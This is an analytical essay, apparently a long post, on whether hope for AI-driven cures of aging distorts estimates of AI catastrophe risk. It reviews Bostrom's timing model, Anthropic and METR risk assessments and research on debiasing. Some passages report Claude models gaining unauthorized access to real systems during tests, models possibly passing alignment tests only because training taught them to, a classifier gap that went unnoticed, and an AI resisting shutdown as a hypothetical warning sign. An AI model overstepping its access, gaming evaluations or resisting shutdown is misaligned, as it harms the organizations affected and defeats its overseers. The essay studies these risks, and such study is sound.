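Recent results suggest that general AI makes specialized tools more useful. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes a test in which Claude models used specialized programs published by other researchers to design proteins that attach to chosen targets, an early step in making some drugs. They succeeded with 14 of 15 targets. In Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), a general-purpose model improved the code of more than 30 such programs in under four weeks and made them about four times as fast on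 average.

Human specialists can run these programs too, but they have usually taken weeks or months to design proteins for one target. Medicine would therefore probably keep advancing with specialized tools alone, though more slowly. Relying on those tools alone is reasonable for someone who can wait. But if they would take until 2070 to cure aging, they can't justify expecting an 80% chance of a cure by 2040.

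Even if specialized tools could cure aging in time, companies are building general AI anyway, so its dangers remain. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that the leading companies are racing to build AI that can improve itself, with superintelligence as the goal. The man can rely on tools to keep him safe only if he also expects companies to stop at specialized tools, or governments to make them stop. Criminals could still misuse those tools, but that is probably much less likely to destroy humanity than general AI is.

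### Could developers align it?

A hopeful person may accept that the AI will be powerful and argue that developers can align it, which means making it reliably pursue what people want. An aligned AI that could cure aging would be no more likely to turn on people than a good doctor. Someone could still ask it to do harm, so to be safe it would also have to refuse dangerous requests, even when its users wanted them carried out.

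Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in detail that the company's models are safe in this sense. It says that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that their known faults would do little expected harm, and that severe hidden faults affecting all of their behavior were very unlikely. The company rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, agreed in October that the risk was low. But in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

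The models of July 2026 have limited capabilities, which is a good reason to think they would not cause a catastrophe. An AI able to cure aging would be far more capable, so that reason would not apply to it. If the man reads that independent experts consider the risk from the July 2026 models low, and assumes the same of the AI he is hoping for, he is relying on the experts' conclusion without the main reason for it.

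The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. METR had much more private data for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

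Capabilities may not stay limited for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models scale.

Models have also misbehaved already. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their environment was real. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, so such behavior seems rare. Rare failures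 are tolerable when each does limited damage, but a single failure by an AI that could design a pandemic might be catastrophic.

Developers may still learn to align far more capable systems. A doctor on LessWrong became less worried because language models had proved easier to steer than expected. This was the right kind of evidence to use because it concerned how AI behaves rather than how much good it could do.

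Such evidence is still weak. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Models may do well on alignment tests only because training taught them to pass those tests. Reasonable people can still be optimistic, but evidence this weak can't justify 99% confidence.

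### Could companies restrict it?

Companies can also build a dangerous AI but limit who can use its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which gives them wider access.

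The safeguards use classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier on the earlier Fable 5 detected a dangerous request or answer, a less capable model answered instead. At first, Anthropic blocked almost all questions about biology. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifiers, which reduced these blocks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then help people interpret lab results and understand symptoms. But the classifiers still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professionals could not use Fable 5 to develop drugs.

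Anthropic can't easily block only the dangerous requests, so drug developers need special access. This shows how hard it is to separate the abilities needed to develop cures from those needed to build weapons. But special access also supports the hope for both cures and safety, because it lets approved researchers work on cures while keeping the same abilities from most people who might build weapons.

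The protection depends on safeguards that can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, says Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, the company raised its rating of one category of chemical and biological risk, though only to "low". Other developers with equally capable models would also have to restrict them, or people refused by one company could go to another.

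Classifiers mainly limit what users can do with an AI, and do much less to stop an AI with aims of its own. To contain such an AI, a company could keep it away from laboratories, money and the internet, and have people check everything it does. But the AI that Amodei expects to transform medicine would work largely on its own. The more a company restricts its independence, the more work people have to do and the longer patients wait. Benton doubts that restrictions would work, and warns that AI smarter than any human may have capabilities "we can't effectively constrain".

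### What a hopeful person has to show

Someone can consistently believe that developers will align very capable AI, keep criminals from using its dangerous abilities and use it to cure aging. Amodei promises cures while taking the dangers seriously. In January 2026 he wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his June warning that "serious AI autonomy risks" might come soon.

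The belief that AI will be safe needs an argument that would also persuade someone with no interest in cures, such as evidence that an alignment method keeps working as models become more capable. The prospect of AI being brilliant at biology is no reason to expect it to be safe, and neither is the tragedy of missing a cure.

Suppose the best argument the man can find supports an 85% chance that very capable AI would be safe. His chance of a cure falls from 81% to about 69% (0.9 × 0.85 × 0.9), and the chance that a catastrophe comes first rises from zero to 13.5%. Knowing these odds, he may still think the gamble is worth taking.

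### Fearing AI while doubting its cures

Some people fear that AI will wipe out humanity but dismiss talk of cures as marketing. They also need to defend their position, because an AI that could outwit every government on Earth could presumably help treat heart disease.

One defense is that destroying things takes less skill than curing people. The Claude models that broke into real systems did not need to know any medicine, and a terrorist could cause a pandemic without understanding aging. AI could therefore become very dangerous some years before it can cure much. This defense works well for someone who worries about misuse, but less well for someone who worries that AI will take control of the world, because taking control would probably require broad skill in science and planning, which would also be useful in medicine.

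A pessimist may instead think that AI could cure aging but will cause a catastrophe first. Suppose she sees a 90% chance of very capable AI by 2040, a 30% chance that such AI would be safe, and a 40% chance that safe AI would succeed in biology. Together, these estimates imply about an 11% chance of a cure and a 63% chance of a catastrophe first. Her views are consistent, and she doubts the cure mainly because she doubts that AI will be safe.

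Someone could find out what a pessimist believes by asking how likely a cure for aging would be if AI turned out to be safe. A pessimist who expects superintelligence and still says 5% should be able to give a reason, such as that trials take too long or that curing aging has limits no intelligence can overcome. If her reason is that companies exaggerate what AI will be able to do, she should probably also lower her estimate of the chance of extinction.

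## Can it be rational to accept a large risk of catastrophe for a chance of cures?

Someone who cares only about people alive today can rationally accept a large risk from superintelligence if success would let them live for centuries. Nick Bostrom makes this case in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. His arithmetic is correct given his assumptions, and the argument holds even for readers who think AI is very dangerous. But it leaves out future generations and makes waiting look worse than it is.

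### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a person can stay safe by refusing to play, but humanity has no such option. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes greatly.

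He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without bypass surgery, the patient may live several more months, but each day carries a small risk of a fatal heart attack, and that risk adds up. The surgery might kill him at once, but if it works, he gains years of better health. The patient's choice depends on how dangerous the operation is, how long he can wait and whether a more skillful surgeon might become available.

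Bostrom takes a person-affecting view throughout the paper, so he counts only people who already exist, whereas in *Astronomical Waste* he counted everyone who might ever live. When LessWrong readers objected to the change, he replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks its consequences are worth working out because it may be one part of a more plausible view.

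### Where the 97% limit comes from

The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that constant rate, a person would live another 1,400 years or so on average (1 / 0.0007).

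If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40 / 1,400, or about 97%

At a 97% risk of death, a person would have a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years. That averages 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have. This is the expected-value rule with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. If success raised remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk by this rule would be 1 − 40 / 60, or 33%.

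The limit is on the risk of extinction, not the risk of losing control of AI. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive, so the tolerable chance of building such a system could be even higher.

These figures give a year of life in the 31st century the same weight as next year. Many people care less about distant years, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, 1,400 years count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years count for about 18. The limit falls to 1 − 18 / 33, or about 44%.

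People may also value each extra year less when they already expect a great many. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Bostrom uses a figure from health economics that makes a life twice as long about 1.7 times as valuable. Better health and greater wealth push the other way, because they make the years after success worth more. His formulas give these limits for launching now rather than never:

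| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 60 years of life after success, no discounting | 33% |
| 1,400 years, no discounting | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life after success twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with extra years losing value | 61% |

### When waiting pays

In reality, people can also launch the AI later, when safety research has made success more likely. But some of the people who hoped to benefit will die during the wait.

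Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *p* now and would be *p*′ in a year, and a person's chance of dying during that year is *h*. If life after success is very long, what matters is the chance of reaching it. That chance is 1 − *p* with a launch today and (1 − *h*) × (1 − *p*′) with a launch in a year. Waiting therefore pays when, approximately,

(*p* − *p*′) / (1 − *p*) > *h*

If safety work would cut the risk from 20% to 18% in a year, the left side is 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%. Bostrom's average person, with 40 years left and a constant hazard, has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which is also 2.5%. The table uses rough hazards for the other two people.

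| Person | Chance of dying within a year | Chance of reaching life after success: launch now | Launch in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy 30-year-old | 0.1% | 80% | 81.9% |
| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 80% | 80.0% |
| 80-year-old | 5% | 80% | 77.9% |

Waiting is better for the 30-year-old, worse for the 80-year-old, and neither for the average person. If the risk of catastrophe kept falling by a tenth each year while the 30-year-old's yearly chance of dying rose by a tenth, she should wait about 15 years, when the risk of catastrophe would be about 4%.

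Some risks are too high even for the old to accept. If the risk were 50% and would fall to 45% in a year, even the 80-year-old should wait, because her chance of living to benefit would rise from 50% to about 52%. With progress at that pace, she should want a launch only once the risk had fallen to about one in three.

Bostrom calculates the best delay for the average person under many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. Progress here is proportional, so a 10% yearly fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%. These results have no discounting:

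| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The figure of 31 years in this table corrects the 14.3 years in Bostrom's. A reader on LessWrong found the mistake, and Bostrom's formula confirms the correction.

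In the model, an early launch is best when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon finished. The longest delays are best at rates in between. Launching immediately at a 95% risk of catastrophe, the result that most alarmed Häggström, is best only if delay would not improve safety at all. In that case, a 3% discount rate makes never launching the best choice instead.

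Discounting has a smaller effect at more moderate risks. For a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, discounting lengthens the best delay in the model from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after success is also twice as good, it is best to launch at once. If extra years lose value as well, the best delay is 1.1 years.

### Why Bostrom would hurry and then pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built AGI, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In one scenario, research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months after AGI exists, then by 25% over the next year, and after that by 5% a year. A starting risk of 20% falls to about 14% after four months and 10.5% after 16 months. Another year of delay would lower it only to about 10%, so the best choice in the model is to end the pause after 16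 months.

This is the basis for his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before putting it into full use. The model even supports speeding up the work that leads to AGI. Suppose AGI is ten years away, and safety research until then would cut a 20% risk by 5% a year. If developers kept to that schedule and paused for about four months, they would launch at a risk of about 8%. If they could build AGI today and pause for 16 months, they would launch at about 10.5%. The faster route scores better in the model because it saves nine years, during which a fifth of the people the model covers would die.

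The advice to hurry and then pause assumes developers who hurry would start from a risk no higher than 20% and learn just as much during the pause. It also assumes they would pause. Bostrom notes that the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it could not stop for 16 months on its own without being overtaken. In his scenario, developers who hurried and then did not pause would run a 20% risk, about twice the level he recommends.

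Bostrom prefers a late pause partly because he thinks an early one could backfire. People might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development could move to secret military programs or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively once it ended. Governments might turn a temporary pause into a permanent ban. These dangers are plausible, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely they are, so he has not shown that a pause would do more harm than good.

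Safety tests would let developers decide when to launch as they learned more. In Bostrom's version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a risk of 5% or 80%. If it passes one test, the chance that it is the dangerous kind falls from 50% to 17% (0.2 / 1.15). If it passes two, the chance falls to about 4%.

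Tests can lengthen or shorten the delay before launch. In one scenario they added almost two years to the average wait and cut the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another they brought the launch forward by two years and raised the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Tests help only if decision-makers are willing to stop when a system fails, and Bostrom's tests cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

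### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar trade-off for income in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to keep using it. Bostrom notes that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the curvature of utility.

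Suppose AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Another year of AI is worth the risk if people value a year of life at less than ten times their yearly income, because the 10% gain in income then outweighs the 1% risk of losing their lives. Suppose they value it at six times their income at first. As they grow richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

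If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people should use AI for 40 years, at a total extinction risk of 33%. If the benefit of extra income shrinks faster, so that no income could raise well-being by more than a sixth, they should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of 4.4%. Two people who differ only in how much they value extra wealth could therefore differ about sevenfold in the risk they accept.

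Jones also found that the planner would tolerate far more risk if AI reduced mortality than if it only made people richer. A person who has plenty of money gains little from more of it, but can still enjoy extra years. By Bostrom's simple rule, doubling remaining life from 40 years to 80 would justify a risk of up to 50%, even if AI made nobody richer.

### Objections to the model

Bostrom's model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but his figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Average remaining life can still be about 40 years because most people alive today will die decades from now. If the aim is for as many of them as possible to survive past the launch, and the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is around nine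 years instead of eight months. The case for hurrying towards AGI and then pausing is also weaker, but it still holds in the ten-year scenario, because about 7% of people would die in the nine years that hurrying saves, which is more than the two percentage points of extra risk.

Several readers objected that cures might come without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for aging would justify waiting much longer to launch it. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. Even a modest medical advance would justify some extra delay. In his basic model, if the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, raising average remaining life from 40 years to 60 lengthens the best delay from eight months to four years.

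But he never estimates how likely such treatments are, and his main results assume no improvement. He told one reader that progress on longevity had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He considers this another reason to pause late. He also thinks AI close to AGI is more likely to raise death rates at first, through new weapons or wars, than to lower them.

The 97% limit also assumes that success brings everyone 1,400 years. Suppose a safe superintelligence had only a 1% chance of delivering this in time for a given person, and otherwise left his lifespan unchanged. His average remaining life after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and his limit would fall to 25%. The same arithmetic applies on average if only one person in a hundred could get the treatment, but the other 99 would risk their lives and gain no extra years.

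Some outcomes may also be worse than death. One reader pointed out that a few powerful people might control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's model leaves out this danger because its only two outcomes are a long life and extinction.

Another common objection is that most people do not want to live for 1,400 years. Häggström expects that the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth a chance of reaching 1,000, and would not accept even 1%. He offers no survey, but a 2013 Pew Research Center survey provides some support. In it, 56% of Americans said they would not want treatments that let them live to at least 120, and the median ideal lifespan was 90. For a 30-year-old who expects to reach 80 and sees no value in living past 90, the limit on acceptable risk is 1 − 50 / 60, or about 17%.

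Bostrom thinks such answers reflect what old age is like now, with its illness, loneliness and loss of independence. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their relatives and other representatives had expected them to give up more. This suggests people may want more life once they are old than they predicted. The study is weaker evidence about living for centuries, which none of those patients had considered.

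All these objections are about the model's numbers or the outcomes it leaves out. Someone who accepts Bostrom's moral view could answer most of them by changing the figures, and most of those changes would lower the acceptable risk or lengthen the wait.

### Objections to the moral premise

Unlike a failed operation, a failed launch would prevent all future generations from existing. Anyone who gives those generations even modest weight will want to wait longer. A reader asked what would happen if people gave up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer. For a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. People would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

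Living people also care about the future. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years leaves this out. Bostrom replied that many people also want their parents to live, and that concern about the end of the world belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimize existential risk, which he set aside. That is a fair way to divide the work, but it means that what most people should want cannot be determined from the paper alone.

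Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, defended the person-affecting view more strongly. He argued that if potential people count, there could be so many that everyone alive today would hardly matter by comparison. He doubted that the public cares much about the distant future, since birth rates are falling and voters keep choosing cheap fossil fuels. He also cited research by Schubert and colleagues, who found that people do not consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

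Barnett's evidence shows that people put the present first, but people who do so can still object strongly to extinction. In Schubert's research, more people judged extinction uniquely bad when prompted to consider its long-term consequences. A person can also give future generations some weight without letting them outweigh everyone alive. The reader who gave up 10% of life expectancy did this, and the delay became about 16 times as long.

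Häggström objects mainly that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom answered a similar objection by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but others can still work out the trade-offs to help the patient choose. He said his analysis does not depend on who should decide.

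That reply defends the calculation, but even a correct calculation would not entitle anyone to act on it. A surgeon must not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the surgeon is right that the operation would lengthen the patient's life. There is little sign that people have agreed to take this risk with AI, since most Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly.

Barnett argues that a forced pause would also harm people who had not agreed to it. He compares it to holding a gun to a surgeon's head while a patient dies. Another reader replied that slowing research is different from killing someone, because the disease kills the patient. Barnett is right that people who die during a pause lose something real, and many of them would have voted against the pause. But a majority can later end a pause, while nobody can reverse extinction, which is a reason to ask for more agreement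 before a launch than before a delay.

Some critics think the argument really describes the interests of a person over 60 with cancer and no family. Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than comfortable people. He adds that a society giving extra weight to its worst-off members should launch sooner than his other models suggest. He thinks the effects of love within families roughly cancel out, because grandparents worry about their grandchildren and the young worry about their parents.

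Concern for family can favor delay on balance. Suppose the 70-year-old man with heart disease has a 4% chance of dying in the next year and his daughter a 0.2% chance, while a year's delay for safety work would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. The delay would lower his chance of living to see a good outcome from AI by about 1.3 percentage points and raise hers by about 1.8. If each values the other's life as much as their own, both should want to wait.

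### Could the argument be a rationalization?

Bostrom's argument is purely for accepting the risk and doesn't depend on lowering the estimate of it. The benefits change only how much risk is acceptable and the best date to proceed. Someone who reasons this way passes the removed-benefit test, because their estimate of the risk would be the same without the benefits.

The argument can still serve as an excuse for a decision already made. One sign is citing the 97% limit without the results on waiting. Anyone who says the exact risk doesn't matter because nobody credible puts it above 97% has misread the paper. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once at a 5% risk and to wait more than nine years at 50%. A healthy 30-year-old who uses the argument to oppose any delay is probably not following it, since by its reasoning she should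 wait in most of the cases where safety is improving.

Someone who longs for a cure may also overestimate the benefit, as many cancer patients who joined early trials did, or dismiss ordinary medicine too quickly. In Bostrom's model, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe falls from 97% to 25% if a very long life is only a 1% chance rather than a certainty, so misjudging the benefit can matter as much as badly misjudging the danger.

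Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage people who are already racing to build superintelligence, such as Dario Amodei. He also suspects that the paper's caveats let Bostrom avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he ends with advice to move quickly, and readers will remember that advice more easily than the caveat. None of this shows that hope led Bostrom to his argument, and a bad motive would not make the arithmetic wrong.

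Barnett's case for speed is easier to question on these grounds, because he says it depends largely on the risk being low. His company also gives him a financial interest in faster AI. It is reasonable to ask whether hope or money has lowered his estimate of the risk, although neither motive would show that the estimate is wrong.

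## How can hopeful people check their estimate of the danger?

Hopeful people can't tell just by examining their own thoughts whether hope has lowered their estimate of the danger. They can take some precautions, but there is little evidence that these work. Psychologists tested several of them on errors other than wishful thinking, and the most relevant experiment on wishful thinking involved baseball fans.

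### Why a motive does not refute a belief

The daughter of the 70-year-old man with heart disease might tell him that he only thinks AI is safe because he wants a cure. She could be right about his motive, and AI could still be safe. Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) traces the term to the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. It would be a genetic fallacy to oppose smoking restrictions just because the Nazis had them, since independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

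Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, compares wishful thinking to asking a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers. Both methods are unreliable, but neither produces more false beliefs than true ones. Learning that someone formed a belief by one of these methods may show that the belief is unjustified, but not that it is false.

The cause of a belief can still affect how much trust it deserves. Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* points out that people trust a chess computer's move because they know how the program searches for moves, even if they can't check the move themselves. Philosophers use the same idea in debunking arguments. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* describes these as arguments that a person should give up a belief if they learn that some process would have led them to it whether or not it was true. For example, someone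 who thinks sunlight is extremely dangerous should give up that belief if they learn that they have a virus that makes people think this.

The man should therefore ask himself whether he would think the danger was small even if it were large. If he would, his belief is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. The doctor on LessWrong who became less worried as language models proved easy to steer seems to be in a better position, because the doctor would presumably have stayed worried if they had not.

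Worsnip argues in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory* that a convenient belief is some evidence of motivated reasoning, and that the person who holds it should become less confident. He disagrees with some philosophers, who think hopeful people can ignore their motives and just ask whether the evidence supports their belief. One of his examples is a billionaire who sincerely believes, on the basis of sophisticated arguments, that income tax is theft. Motivated reasoning feels like following the evidence, so the billionaire can't tell by examining his own thinking whether he has weighed the arguments fairly.

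Not every possible bias should shake a belief. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) imagines an experiment in which people read data suggesting that pets help chronically ill patients. Afterwards, the experimenters tell them that hidden images had pushed half of them towards that conclusion. A participant can't argue that she must have been in the other half because pets do help, since that assumes what is in doubt. She has a good independent reason to think she may be mistaken, whereas someone who only knows that hidden images exist does not.

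Pessimists have motives too, such as dread or pride in having warned early, so correcting for motives can't always mean raising the estimate of danger. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk* notes that people could miss out on AI's benefits if they overestimate the danger.

### What a numerical correction would look like

If the man knew how much hope had lowered his estimate, he could reverse the effect. It is easiest to do this with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.11. If hope had cut the odds by a factor of 1.4, he would multiply them by 1.4 to get about 0.156, and then convert back:

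0.156 / (1 + 0.156) = 13.5%

Adding a fixed number of percentage points would work badly for small risks, because it would treat a move from 1% to 4.5% as no bigger than one from 50% to 53.5%. The table shows how the correction would change other estimates.

| Stated chance of catastrophe | If hope had cut the odds by a factor of 1.4 | If hope had halved the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
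| 10% | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| 30% | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| 50% | 58.3% | 66.7% |

Both factors are illustrations, not measured effects of hope on estimates of AI risk. Vavova points out that people generally can't correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them. The man may also have adjusted for his hopes already, in which case correcting again would make his estimate too high.

A correction from 10% to 13.5% would rarely settle a dispute about policy. Under the expected-value rule, it would change the man's mind only if the highest risk he would accept lay between those two figures. If his limit were 33%, he would still want companies to go ahead, and if it were 2%, he would already have been against it. Such a correction would also do little to narrow the gap between people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50%.

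### An experiment with baseball fans

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, compares a person who may be biased to a pilot flying at high altitude. Lack of oxygen impairs the pilot's reasoning without her noticing, so she needs an oxygen detector and can't trust her fuel calculations just because she feels clear-headed. Hopeful people likewise need a check on their estimate of the danger that doesn't depend on how unbiased they feel.

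One check is to state the probability of a catastrophe before thinking about the benefits. Russo and Corbin (2016), in *Not by desire alone*, tested a similar idea with 708 baseball fans. They suspected that part of desirability bias comes from cognitive consistency, the wish for one's beliefs and preferences to agree. A fan who wants his team to win can make the two agree by raising his estimate of its chances. But if he has just read the facts about the game and has to make a forecast first, he might make the forecast agree with the facts instead.

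Each fan considered eight real games, including one with their favorite team. They read the two teams' records, the starting pitchers' statistics, and where and when the game would be. They then answered two questions in a randomly assigned order. One asked which team they wanted to win and how much they cared. The other asked which team would win, regardless of what they wanted, and how confident they were. Russo and Corbin measured bias by subtracting the average forecast of four statistical models from the chance that fans gave their favorite team.

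After four games, some fans spent three minutes on a puzzle meant to make them want consistency. They had to explain why most people today reject the prejudices of a century ago as wrong in themselves, although people have basically not changed since then. The others got an easier version without the contradiction. Everyone then read about the evolution of the horse for three minutes before the last four games.

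| Question answered first | Average bias without the puzzle, in percentage points | Average bias after the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Which team do you want to win? | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| Which team will win? | 15.5 | 6.2 |

The fans who did the puzzle and made their forecast first were 59% less biased than the fans who did not do the puzzle. Without the puzzle, changing the order made no reliable difference. Writing down a probability of catastrophe before thinking about cures therefore probably does little to keep hope from biasing it. Fans still have their favorite team in mind when the question about it comes second, and sick people are even less likely to forget their illness.

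The puzzle increased the bias when fans stated their preference first. A person who starts from the hope of a cure and then tries to form a consistent view of AI might likewise end up more biased than someone who tolerates some inconsistency.

The group with the smallest bias had only 78 fans and still showed some bias. In a related analysis, the plausible reduction ranged from about 4 to 14 points. The fans also had clear facts to be consistent with, such as a team's record of wins and losses. A person estimating the risk from AI has fewer such facts, so the method may work less well for them.

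### Other checks and their evidence

*Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) reviews ways to reduce biases that could affect decisions about AI. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend no general remedy for optimism or pessimism, because people vary so much and many factors affect both. Most of their evidence comes from experiments on other biases, and they call for field tests in the places where people make decisions about AI.

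| Proposal | Evidence that Roy-Stang and Davies give |
|---|---|
| Record forecasts and the reasons for them | Reduced hindsight bias, the feeling that one knew the outcome all along |
| List reasons why a judgment may be wrong | Reduced anchoring, which means staying too close to the first number one hears |
| Pay for accurate forecasts | Reduced anchoring |
| Have software present counterarguments | A study of confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes |
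| Ask people who are not involved in a project to evaluate it | None for this use; they suggest it might help |
| Get AI companies to commit in advance to responses if dangerous abilities appear | None for this use; they suggest it might help |

Considering the opposite takes little effort and is probably worth doing. A hopeful person could write down the three best reasons to think that AI is more dangerous than they estimate, and a pessimist should do the reverse. This takes more work than reading a warning about bias, but a warning is often not enough. Roy-Stang and Davies report that knowing about anchoring doesn't prevent it, and that warning people about following the crowd did not stop them from doing so in financial decisions.

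The affect heuristic is a reason to have different people judge the risks and the benefits. A company could ask some evaluators to study only the evidence of danger. They would still have heard that AI may cure diseases, and they would bring their own hopes and fears. But an outsider can at least notice a weak argument that suits the company, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report.

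People can also name in advance what would change their minds. The man might decide that a serious incident, such as an AI system resisting shutdown outside a test, would raise his estimate. He should then work out how far a year without one would lower it. Say he puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and thinks such an incident has a 50% chance of happening this year if a catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. An incident should raise his estimate to about 22% (0.05 / 0.23), and a year without one should lower it to about 6.5% (0.05 / 0.77).

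If a hopeful person starts by estimating the danger at 10%, then lowers that estimate after every quiet year but finds an excuse for every incident, he is probably favoring welcome news, as voters did with polls before the 2016 election. Writing down beforehand which incidents would raise his estimate would make this easier to spot. It wouldn't show that his original 10% was right, and he could still choose incidents he never expects to happen.

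Paying for accuracy works best when people can find the right answer by thinking harder. People often mistakenly judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Roy-Stang and Davies cite an experiment in which small payments cut the share of people who made this mistake from 58% to 33%. When people could consult two others, 17% made it. Payment has been less effective against wishful thinking. The football fans stayed biased even with money at stake, and in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, larger prizes helped mainly when people could count the dots.

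Payment also has a problem when the forecast is about extinction, because nobody could collect a prize afterwards. A forecaster who cares only about the money should therefore say that the risk is zero. It would be better to pay for forecasts on questions that people will live to see answered, such as whether an AI system will break into a real company's network in the next year.

### What a listener may fairly do

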